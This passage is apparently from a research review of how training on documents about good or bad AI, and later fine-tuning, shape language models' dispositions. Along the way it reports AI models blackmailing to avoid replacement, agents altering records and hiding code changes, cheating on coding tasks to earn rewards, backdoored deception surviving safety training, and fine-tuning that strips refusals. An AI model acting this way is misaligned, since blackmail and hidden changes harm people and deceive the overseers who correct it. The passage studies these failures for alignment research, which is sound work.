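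The unfiltered model's 45% is harder to interpret. The team asked every question with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one answer position, so part of its score may reflect indecision rather than an inclination to misbehave.

Each version was also pretrained only once. Two runs on identical data might have given different results, as Chang and colleagues found with jailbreaks. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 34% against 9%, but it could explain 34% against 28%.

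### Adding the documents late

In other versions, the team added the documents only at the end of training. These versions started from the unfiltered model's checkpoints, so differences between pretraining runs can't explain the results.

| When the model saw the documents | Aligned documents, base | Aligned documents, fine-tuned | Misaligned documents, base | Misaligned documents, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
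| Throughout (5.5 billion tokens) | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| During midtraining (500 million) | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| After midtraining (500 million) | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

These figures are for the article questions, where the unfiltered model scored 45% before fine-tuning and 34% afterwards. Adding a tenth of the documents at the end of pretraining lowered the fine-tuned rate as much as spreading documents throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model instead of pretraining a new one.

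This also weakens the claim that the effect is specific to pretraining. A commenter on an early draft by Tice and colleagues asked for a comparison with an ordinary pretrained model that was then trained on the same documents. The version trained on the documents after midtraining is close to that, and it did about as well. The effect seems to depend on training on the documents before the model learns to chat, rather than on training on them early.

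Surprisingly, the model that saw misaligned documents throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions 21% of the time after fine-tuning, less often than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that more early exposure to bad behaviour may help a model represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for fine-tuning to suppress.

That explanation is plausible, but this model was already behaving oddly. Its rate of misaligned choices fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed, and the team could not explain why. Misaligned documents added late made the fine-tuned models worse than the unfiltered one, as one would expect, so the timing of such documents may matter as much as their number.

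Fine-tuning made some of the aligned models slightly worse. The rate for the model with documents after midtraining rose from 1% to 9%, or to 15% without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in the fine-tuning data, which mostly concern users who want help with something harmful and include little about an AI pursuing power or deceiving its developers.

Ordinary training can also produce low misalignment scores without any of these documents. On the same article questions and with the same prompt, the finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chose misaligned actions 13% of the time, and its OLMo 2 predecessor did so 8% of the time. Tice and colleagues took most of their fine-tuning data from Olmo 3, yet their unfiltered model scored 34%, so the gap must come from something else, such as Olmo 3's much longer pretraining, its extra midtraining data or its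 final stage of reinforcement learning. A stronger starting model might therefore gain less from the aligned documents than the 6.9-billion-parameter model did.

### What the documents left unchanged

The aligned documents had a fairly narrow effect. They barely changed the base models' scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. They lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but fine-tuning removed most of the differences between models on these traits.

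Training on aligned documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned documents.

Fiction had much less effect than the main documents. The team tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, and a separate collection of stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Most of the text in a novel is plot and scenery, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not be able to apply a story's lesson about friendship to a decision about designing its successor.

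An early draft of the study made the stronger claim that further fine-tuning on about 120 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice and Python questions undid the benefits of safety training. It reported that the unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents returned to the rates they had shown before fine-tuning. This would have been good evidence that fine-tuning hides an older disposition without removing it, and it matched what researchers call elasticity.

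The finding did not hold up when the team trained on about 730 million tokens with a slightly different mix. All the models stayed close to the rates they had reached after fine-tuning. In a note on the draft, Tice and colleagues now say they were "mostly reading tea leaves". The benefit of the aligned documents survived this further training, but so did the benefits of ordinary safety training.

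Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points in the models trained with aligned documents. There was only one run per version, so some of this drop could be chance.

### A larger model with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a bigger experiment that found a much smaller effect. Tomek Korbak and his co-authors took a pretrained model similar in size to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned documents. A third copy skipped this step.

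All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team deliberately left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

On the multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on aligned documents best and the one trained on misaligned documents worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, especially on the textbook questions, and all three copies chose the aligned action much more often. OpenAI writes in its introduction that the harm from misaligned documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, but it still describes a clear difference between the three copies in its detailed results.

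The order did not hold across seven chat tests, which included deception in replies to real ChatGPT conversations and a version of the blackmail scenario. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The aligned copy did better on blackmail, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing.

Both copies did at least as well as the one without documents on every chat test. If documents about bad AIs help as much as documents about good ones, the model can't simply be imitating the AIs it has read about. OpenAI suggests that either kind makes alignment more salient, so the model learns good behaviour more easily in later training. The documents might instead have made the model better at noticing when someone is testing it, but the experiment didn't check this.

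In the agent tests, the model had opportunities to break rules secretly or to cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. Average scores for the three copies did not differ significantly. The aligned copy did best on tests of falsified logs and collusion between agents, and worst on one that involved checking long documents.

### Why are the results so different?

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
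|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in late versions | 340 million tokens |
| Safety examples in fine-tuning | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Mathematics, coding and reasoning |
| Tests | Multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice, chat and agent tests |

The amount of text doesn't obviously explain the result, because 340 million tokens isn't far below the 500 million that worked well in the late versions. But OpenAI's model had presumably trained on far more text beforehand. Lu and colleagues found that a fixed amount of safety text had little lasting effect when it was a tiny fraction of the earlier training, and the same could be true here.

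Scale and reinforcement learning could each also have weakened the effect. But OpenAI gave all the tests to the same three models, so neither these factors nor the number of documents can easily explain why the effect survived on only one kind of test. The best explanation is how closely each test resembled the documents. A multiple-choice scenario about a scheming AI is very similar to a news story about one, while an impossible coding problem is not.

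If so, the large effect that Tice and colleagues found may have been just as narrow. Their models were too weak for agent tests, and they didn't test open conversation. Their result shows that documents can have a lasting influence on how a model answers questions about AI conduct, but it doesn't show whether they also affect how the model behaves.

OpenAI's result does not show whether more documents, or documents of another kind, would have worked better. It is also weak evidence about what happens when a developer follows the documents with safety training designed to build on them, as Anthropic does.

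### Training Claude on its constitution

Anthropic's work began after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, rather than safety training accidentally rewarding such behaviour or other parts of fine-tuning encouraging it. Nearly all of the safety data consisted of conversations without tools, so it taught Claude little about how to act as an agent. In that unfamiliar situation, Claude fell back on what its pretraining data suggested an AI would do in a dramatic story.

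In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had improved the Claude character more than it had improved the model's general picture of AI systems.

The team trained base models on synthetic documents before ordinary chat fine-tuning. They first tried 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but misconduct fell significantly. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

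Fiction worked here, although it had failed for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models are larger, and many of its stories describe the character's reasoning and emotions, such as how it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. The blackmail test also reads like a story, so fiction may be closer to that test than to multiple-choice questions. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

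The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model in environments that reward harmless behaviour, and the versions that had started with the constitution documents kept their advantage. This is an easier test than OpenAI's, because the later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. The team doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards favoured cheating.

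Changing the fine-tuning data could be at least as effective. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on a set of three scenarios that included blackmail. Fine-tuning on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which users face ethical dilemmas and Claude advises them reduced this to about 1%. The comparison with the 65% and 19% figures isn't exact, since the tests and starting models differ, but it shows that a developer can fix a behaviour that comes from pretraining without changing the pretraining documents.

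Anthropic has used these methods on its commercial models since Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that this model could reproduce long passages of the constitution from memory. Anthropic confirmed that the text had been part of its training. Reciting a document is an ability rather than a disposition, but the experimental models that had memorized more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less.

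However, the models hadn't fully identified with the character in the documents. Their answers differed depending on whether they were asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. A later set of case studies from Anthropic describes other failures, in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change and coached a human to act for them.

### Deciding what an example means

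*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how documents and fine-tuning might work together. It starts from the ambiguity of example conversations. An assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie might value affordable things, or American things, or just cream cheese.

Researchers wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by a fondness for American culture. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The model trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the model trained on the American culture documents took more pro-American positions on political questions.

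The persona selection model would predict this. The conversations about cheese fit both characters equally well, so which one the language model adopts depends on the documents it was trained on beforehand.

The team then applied the method to agents that discover they may be replaced and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent it. The specification for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with no tools.

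| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these results. This may help explain OpenAI's negative finding, since its models trained on documents about aligned AIs but never on examples of the Assistant behaving that way. Anthropic's models did improve after training on documents and only general chat data, but those documents described Claude by name, and some of the chat data came from Claude's regular training.

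The advantage of the documents shrinks as fine-tuning grows. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. At the small end, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many examples to do as well without the documents. At the large end, Qwen3 did as well without them if its examples included written reasoning, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The documents may therefore matter little for a model that gets a very large amount of reasoning training, but both methods scored almost perfectly on this test, so it can't show whether a difference remains.

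Google DeepMind researchers had more trouble with the same approach. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on invented forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with certain good traits, and then on conversations that display those traits. The conversations improved results on all four safety tests, including one in which the model must resist a simulated therapy client who wants a delusion confirmed. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the conversations.

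The team needed many weeks to get any benefit from the documents, and early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Some of the first models could list the intended traits when asked about important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team also suspects that documents contrived to display a trait teach a model to display it whether or not the situation calls for it.

### Is pretraining a minority influence?

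The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has had to respond to the charge that publishing stories about dangerous AI helps create it. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group argues that pretraining influences a model's values less than fine-tuning does, and that its relative influence will shrink.

The essay, written when Claude 4 was current, notes that Claude behaves mostly like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be and very little like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share Anthropic's concern for animals, which most writing on the internet does not. The essay attributes Claude's misbehavior, such as flattering users, more often to fine-tuning rewards than to pretraining text.

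The evidence largely supports the view that fine-tuning can change a model's values. A modest amount of fine-tuning can reverse a model's political opinions. Sycophancy is a weaker example because base models already defer to answers someone else states, although fine-tuning adds much of the rest.

The essay also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment. After researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that it constantly exploits flaws in its tasks to earn rewards, it did so more often. Even simple fine-tuning aimed at this behaviour removed most of the effect, though one condition showed a slight increase that the researchers didn't explain. The AI Futures Project adds that these documents were far more prominent in training than any story on the web would be.

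The essay bases its prediction on the expected growth of reinforcement learning. It cites an estimate that reasoning training would grow from 1–10% of computation to half by 2026. It concedes that nobody has shown that a stage's share of computation equals its share of influence over values.

The AI Futures Project also expects long training on hard problems to make models value success and power for their own sake. Early evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* finds that models trained only with reinforcement learning learned many ways to cheat on coding tasks, and cheated somewhat in other settings, but showed almost no wider misalignment. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, reinforcement learning had more influence than the documents, as the AI Futures Project would predict. But scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement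 learning continued, even without safety data.

Reinforcement learning can also train good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in subjects outside the training data. So more reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model's values worse, even if it weakens the influence of pretraining.

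A reader of the AI Futures essay replied that pretraining could still determine how a model behaves in situations far enough outside the fine-tuning data. Anthropic's account of the blackmail results describes such a case. On this view, pretraining may have little influence on an average conversation but a great deal on a rare, high-stakes one, and measuring average behaviour in ordinary conversations would miss the larger effect.

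Another reply is that the starting point affects what reinforcement learning does. Geodesic Research, the group behind the study by Tice and colleagues, illustrates what it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model solves a coding problem honestly in 10% of attempts, cheats successfully in 1% and fails in the rest. The grading program can't detect cheating, so both kinds of success earn 1 point and failure earns 0.

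Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, a basic form of reinforcement learning changes the score behind each option's probability at a rate proportional to

p × (reward − average reward)

where p is the option's current probability. The average reward is 0.11, so the rate is 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 for honest solutions and 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089 for cheating. Training therefore strengthens honesty ten times as fast, even though both earn the same reward. If all failures count as a single option, honest solutions outnumber cheating by about 250 to 1 by the time 99% of attempts succeed, compared with 10 to 1 at the start. Had the model begun with the two rates reversed, cheating would have won by the same margin.

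In this example, more reinforcement learning makes the starting point matter more. This result depends on cheating and honest work being rewarded equally. If cheating succeeds more often, long enough training will favour it, and a good starting point only delays the change. The example also leaves out how a real network generalizes between similar answers.

The AI Futures Project's practical arguments are easier to accept. One more story is too little text to have much effect, and the experiments support this, since even the smallest intervention by Tice and colleagues added hundreds of millions of tokens. If text about AI does matter, developers can filter it or add better examples, which is easier than persuading everyone to stop writing about the risks. O'Brien, a co-author of the Tice study, likewise thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but doubts that it is clearly the most pressing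 danger.

Geodesic Research now sees long reinforcement learning as a likely cause of misalignment in leading models. It has moved its research from full pretraining to midtraining and early supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and is testing whether these stages can prepare a model to resist bad habits that later rewards encourage. Most of this work uses Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model roughly as capable as o4-mini.

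In one such experiment, which Young summarizes, the team midtrained Nemotron on documents saying that AIs can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a new token, but are aligned otherwise. This is meant to make the model associate any misconduct it later learns with that mode, so that it doesn't spread to the Assistant's ordinary behaviour. The team reports that this lets it control where misalignment spreads. O'Brien described earlier results from related work as modestly positive, but not yet ready for production models.

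## Does fine-tuning overwrite a disposition or cover it?

Suppose a base model often flatters people when set up as an assistant, but rarely does so after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have overwritten the tendency, leaving the model no more likely to return to flattery than one that never had it. Or the tendency may still be in the parameters, with fine-tuning suppressing it in the situations people usually test. Either way, the model would get the same score on an ordinary test of sycophancy. The difference would appear only when someone trained the model further or used it in a setting the developer hadn't anticipated.

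### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim that fine-tuning changes little is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Under this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

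"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, people judged the model's replies at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and Google Bard's 58% of the time. They also tended to prefer its replies to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 Alpaca examples. It could hold a coherent conversation over several turns, although none of the 1,000 examples was a dialogue.

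Token-by-token comparisons of base and fine-tuned models fit this picture. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) cites work showing that the changes fall mainly on the first tokens of a reply and on tokens that mark its style. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Lin and colleagues found that the difference between the two models shrinks as the reply gets longer. They also got a base model to follow instructions using only a well-designed prompt.

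However, the hypothesis is about knowledge and abilities. Under it, the Assistant's manner comes from fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could still set most dispositions. The LIMA experiment also suggests that some dispositions take more than a few examples to train. The training set had 13 replies that turned down a harmful or malicious request. The finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

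### How much does fine-tuning add?

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond the first few fine-tuning examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by retraining only its output layer, and finds that reasoning tasks need more than that.

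Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides lack a shared measure. They propose one:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with parameters θ

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of added parameters. If a short program is enough, most of the information the task requires was already in the model.

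Without an added program, the three base models in the study solved between 3% and 30% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72%. A program the size of a photograph raised it to 78%, and much longer ones did little better. Most of the improvement therefore takes very little information, as the hypothesis predicts, although the last few points take a great deal, as its critics say.

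Fine-tuning also makes those abilities much easier to reach. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while the finished model gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. This may be partly because the fine-tuning data included training examples for the same test.

Other studies also find that fine-tuned models inherit much of their ability from their base models. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, fine-tuned 90 models and found that their scores correlated with those of the base models when the base models were given worked examples. Confidence, which is closer to a disposition, may be less stable. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models on nine data mixes and checked whether the differences between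 them survived SFT. The average correlation between accuracy before and after SFT was 0.49 in models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 in models with 1 billion. For confidence, the correlation fell from 0.66 in the smaller models to 0.41 in the larger ones. With only two model sizes, this is weak evidence of a trend.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour under further training. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, which means that a pretrained model's behaviour is hard to change, and rebound, which means that the more fine-tuning has changed a model, the faster it returns.

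The argument relies on treating a language model as a way of compressing data. A model that gives a token probability p can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. A model trained on several datasets must use one code for all of them, and the best shared code fits the largest dataset most closely.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of a million pretraining examples are refusals, and so are all of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. A model that fits both sets combined as well as possible refuses 20.79% of the time. Adding 1,000 examples with no refusals lowers that rate to 20.77%. This raises the average loss on the fine-tuning examples by about 0.001, but changes the average loss on the pretraining examples by only about 0.00001. The model already fits the pretraining examples almost as well as it can, so a small change in its refusal rate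 hardly affects its loss on them.

The pretraining set in this example is a hundred times larger than the fine-tuning set, and its loss changes a hundred times less. Ji and colleagues prove a general version:

rate of change for the small dataset ≈ k × rate of change for the large dataset

where k is the size of the large dataset divided by the size of the small one. They compare this to two springs in a row, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more. The proof assumes that all text consists of two symbols, that the datasets are distinct and independent, and that the probabilities of replies follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common replies and a long tail of rare ones. Ji and colleagues regard the last assumption as the theory's main limitation.

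A bigger problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together. In the example, 10,000 refusals raise the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and has a far greater effect, such as raising Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 21% to 99%. This large effect could fit the theorem if pretraining data contains few requests in chat format. But fine-tuning data would then be the larger dataset for those prompts, and the theorem would imply that the assistant's behaviour is the stable one.

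### The experiments on elasticity

To test for resistance to fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected replies from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later replies, and later checkpoints on earlier replies. The second direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the replies are, so the earlier checkpoints' replies may have been easier to learn.

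In the rebound experiment, models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on a smaller number of negative or unsafe ones. Models that had trained on more positive or safe examples started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens).

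These results show that a small amount of contrary training can reverse fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the second dataset directly taught the opposite behaviour. A model would move towards that behaviour even if it retained nothing of its earlier state, and a model that starts with more of the fine-tuned behaviour can lose more of it. Applying the trend with size to today's assistants is also an extrapolation, because they have far more than 7 billion parameters.

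### Is pretraining what pulls the model back?

Huang and colleagues offer an explanation in which pretraining has no special role. SFT raises the probability of the training reply and lowers the probability of whatever the model would currently write. If the model nearly always opens a refusal with the same words, training on almost anything else pushes those words down hard. In the simplest version of their formula, the resulting force on the rate of aligned replies is

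rebound = −S · c₊ + (1 − S) · c₋

S is the probability of an aligned reply. The number c₊ measures how concentrated the aligned replies are on a few wordings, and c₋ does the same for all other replies. Ten equally likely wordings give a value of 0.1, and a single wording gives 1.

For a model that gives aligned replies 90% of the time, the rebound is −0.08 if both kinds of reply have ten wordings. If the aligned replies have only one wording, it is −0.89, about eleven times as strong. For a model that gives aligned replies only 10% of the time, with ten wordings for each kind, the rebound is +0.08, so training pushes it back towards alignment. In this version, if both kinds of reply are equally concentrated, the rebound is zero when the two kinds are equally likely, whatever the base model did.

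The results match both predictions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on misaligned replies, and a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the misalignment. They also trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later data was Alpaca, which is unrelated to safety. This is a better test than training on opposing data, but the models had already trained on Alpaca before the safety data, so it wasn't new to them.

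This explanation is also limited, because the formula covers only SFT on limited data and Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the forces directly in a language model. But the size of the pretraining data alone doesn't easily explain why misaligned models return to their earlier behaviour, unless that behaviour happened to match the pretraining data. The explanation is also useful to developers, since they can vary training data more easily than they can shrink the pretraining set.

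### The opening words of a refusal

Safety training is fragile partly because it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave the same requests to the base model, with and without a refusal already written at the start of its reply. It gave harmful answers 69% of the time without one, but only 2% of the time when the reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the same opening reduced the rate from 85% to 1%.

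Pretraining had already taught the models how to continue a refusal, so fine-tuning only needed to make the opening of a refusal likely. To see whether fine-tuning did more, Qi and colleagues took written answers to harmful requests and compared the probabilities that the chat and base models assigned to each token. These probabilities differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. If a reply gets past its opening without a refusal, the chat model behaves much more like the base model.

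Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after it has started to comply with a harmful request. The example replies that people write don't start helping with a crime and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always refuses at once almost never starts to comply, so it gets little practice in stopping partway.

The model's recognition of harm persists further into a reply than its tendency to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that internal activations distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones far into the text, and more clearly as the reply continues. The model can represent the harm and still continue the reply, just as a base model can have an activation direction for harmful requests without tending to refuse them.

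Developers can extend the effect of fine-tuning beyond the first few words of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. This made the chat model differ from the base model further into a reply and often made it more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied preference training in stages instead of all at once. Between 20 and 100 tokens into a harmful reply, the average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a conversation before deciding how to respond, and the effect of training is spread over that assessment rather than the first few words.

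Changes that affect more of a reply seem more likely to survive further training, though they won't necessarily do so. Qi and colleagues found that when fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, the probabilities of the first tokens of its replies changed most. The safety training lasted longer when they limited how much those probabilities could change.

### What later training removes and what survives

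Further fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and a Mistral model complied with more harmful requests after training on school maths, film-review sentiment or code.

When harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the safety training may still be there, even though the model seems to have returned to its base state. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that such fine-tuning mainly disturbed parts of the network near the output, while general abilities declined only slightly. A few safety examples then restored refusal. They infer that the internal representations of safety survived and only lost their connection to the reply. If so, the later training covered the refusals, much as safety training may have covered the base model's compliance.

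Some fine-tuned behaviours survive training meant to remove them. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to behave deceptively only in response to a trigger. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, the last of which made the model better at concealing it. This counts against the idea that fine-tuned models generally revert to their pretrained dispositions, since a base model would not have had this behaviour. It also shows that later fine-tuning can cover a trait from earlier fine-tuning without overwriting it.

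Useful behaviour can last as well. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the opposite. He tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks such as freeing disk space, where the danger is a careless action rather than a harmful request. He trained them for safety with DPO, then for helpfulness alone, and computed

persistence = [safety(both) − safety(helpfulness only)] / [safety(safety only) − safety(helpfulness only)]

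For example, suppose a model's safety score is 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.0 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.26 after both in sequence. Persistence is then (2.26 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0), or 84%, which matches the average Plaut found.

The training method probably explains some of this. The second stage used DPO with the safety-trained model as the frozen reference, so the penalty for diverging from the reference discouraged moving away from safe behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that SFT on an even mix of opinions removed a political preference that DPO on such a mix left largely in place. Plaut suggests another reason: safety and helpfulness overlap in these tasks, so a safe model is already close to a helpful one.

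### Does long training build something new?

Du and colleagues, who found large changes in refusal directions, also looked at factual knowledge. There, fine-tuning kept the old representations and added new ones, so it did more than reweight what pretraining supplied. Base and fine-tuned models stored the same facts in nearly identical places. Internal states copied from the base model into the fine-tuned one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed.

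Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, find that fine-tuning on written reasoning activates more new attention heads than reinforcement learning does. When they fine-tuned a small Qwen maths model on written reasoning, many heads that had played no part before became active, and most stayed active until the end of training. Disabling about ten of them drove the model's test scores close to zero. Reinforcement learning activated fewer heads, which switched on and off as the reward rose and fell. Disabling some new heads in another model, with 7 billion parameters, raised its scores on several tests, so new heads may not always help.

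*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that reinforcement learning makes small changes. The study tracked features in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant as it trained on maths. About ten changed substantially, mostly ones related to layout, such as breaks between steps. Strengthening these features in the original model raised its share of correct, properly formatted answers from 5% to 19%, about the same as reinforcement learning achieved. But 2,000 further steps of training raised the share of correct answers in any format from 30% to 41%, so longer training did improve its reasoning.

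Papers disagree about whether such gains count as new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can learn to solve problems it previously couldn't by getting better at each step and then combining the steps. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) holds that reinforcement learning creates abilities only when combined with something that widens what the model can reach, such as search or interaction with an environment. Both papers are about abilities, so they leave open whether long training can also create a disposition that no character in the pretraining data had.

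### Telling the two apart

Three observations would help to separate an overwritten trait from a covered one, and each needs a comparison model.

| Test | If overwritten | If covered | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train further on unrelated data | The trait stays at its new level | It moves back towards its old level | The original model after the same further training |
| Train the trait back in | As slow as in a model that never had it | Faster | A model with the same abilities that never had the trait |
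| Try unusual contexts | No more common than in a model that never had it | The old behaviour reappears | A model that never had the trait, in the same contexts |

Without the first comparison, it is easy to mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for a partial reversal of earlier training. Suppose training reduces a model's rate of sycophancy from 50% to 10%, and unrelated fine-tuning then raises it to 20%, which appears to undo a quarter of the improvement. If the same fine-tuning also raises the original model's rate from 50% to 60%, it may simply make any model more sycophantic.

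*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) used several methods to make Gemma and Llama models less likely to follow misleading cues in a question, then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions. Without a control, the Gemma models seemed to lose between 19% and 45% of the improvement. After subtracting the increase in cue following that the same fine-tuning caused in the original model, the loss for every method was too small to distinguish from variation between seeds. One method on Llama showed a larger loss, but its margin of error also included zero. Many reports that safety training wears off lack this control. The early draft by Tice and colleagues also lacked it, and the apparent return to pretrained behaviour it reported disappeared in a larger run.

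Relearning experiments give the clearest evidence that some of a disposition can survive fine-tuning against it. Huang and colleagues trained models on a behaviour for different lengths of time, trained it out until each model scored about the same as it had originally, and then trained it back in. Models originally trained for longer relearned the behaviour faster, whether it involved safety, emergent misalignment or the tone of film reviews. Since the models had scored about the same before relearning, something the behavioural test missed must have survived the reversal.

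The same test is harder to apply to a trait from pretraining. A model that represents villains well may quickly learn to act like one, even if it had no tendency to do so before. The comparison model therefore has to be able to represent the trait without being disposed to show it. Tice and colleagues' models come close. They were the same size and their training differed only in the text about AI, but filtering out that text also removed knowledge about AI.

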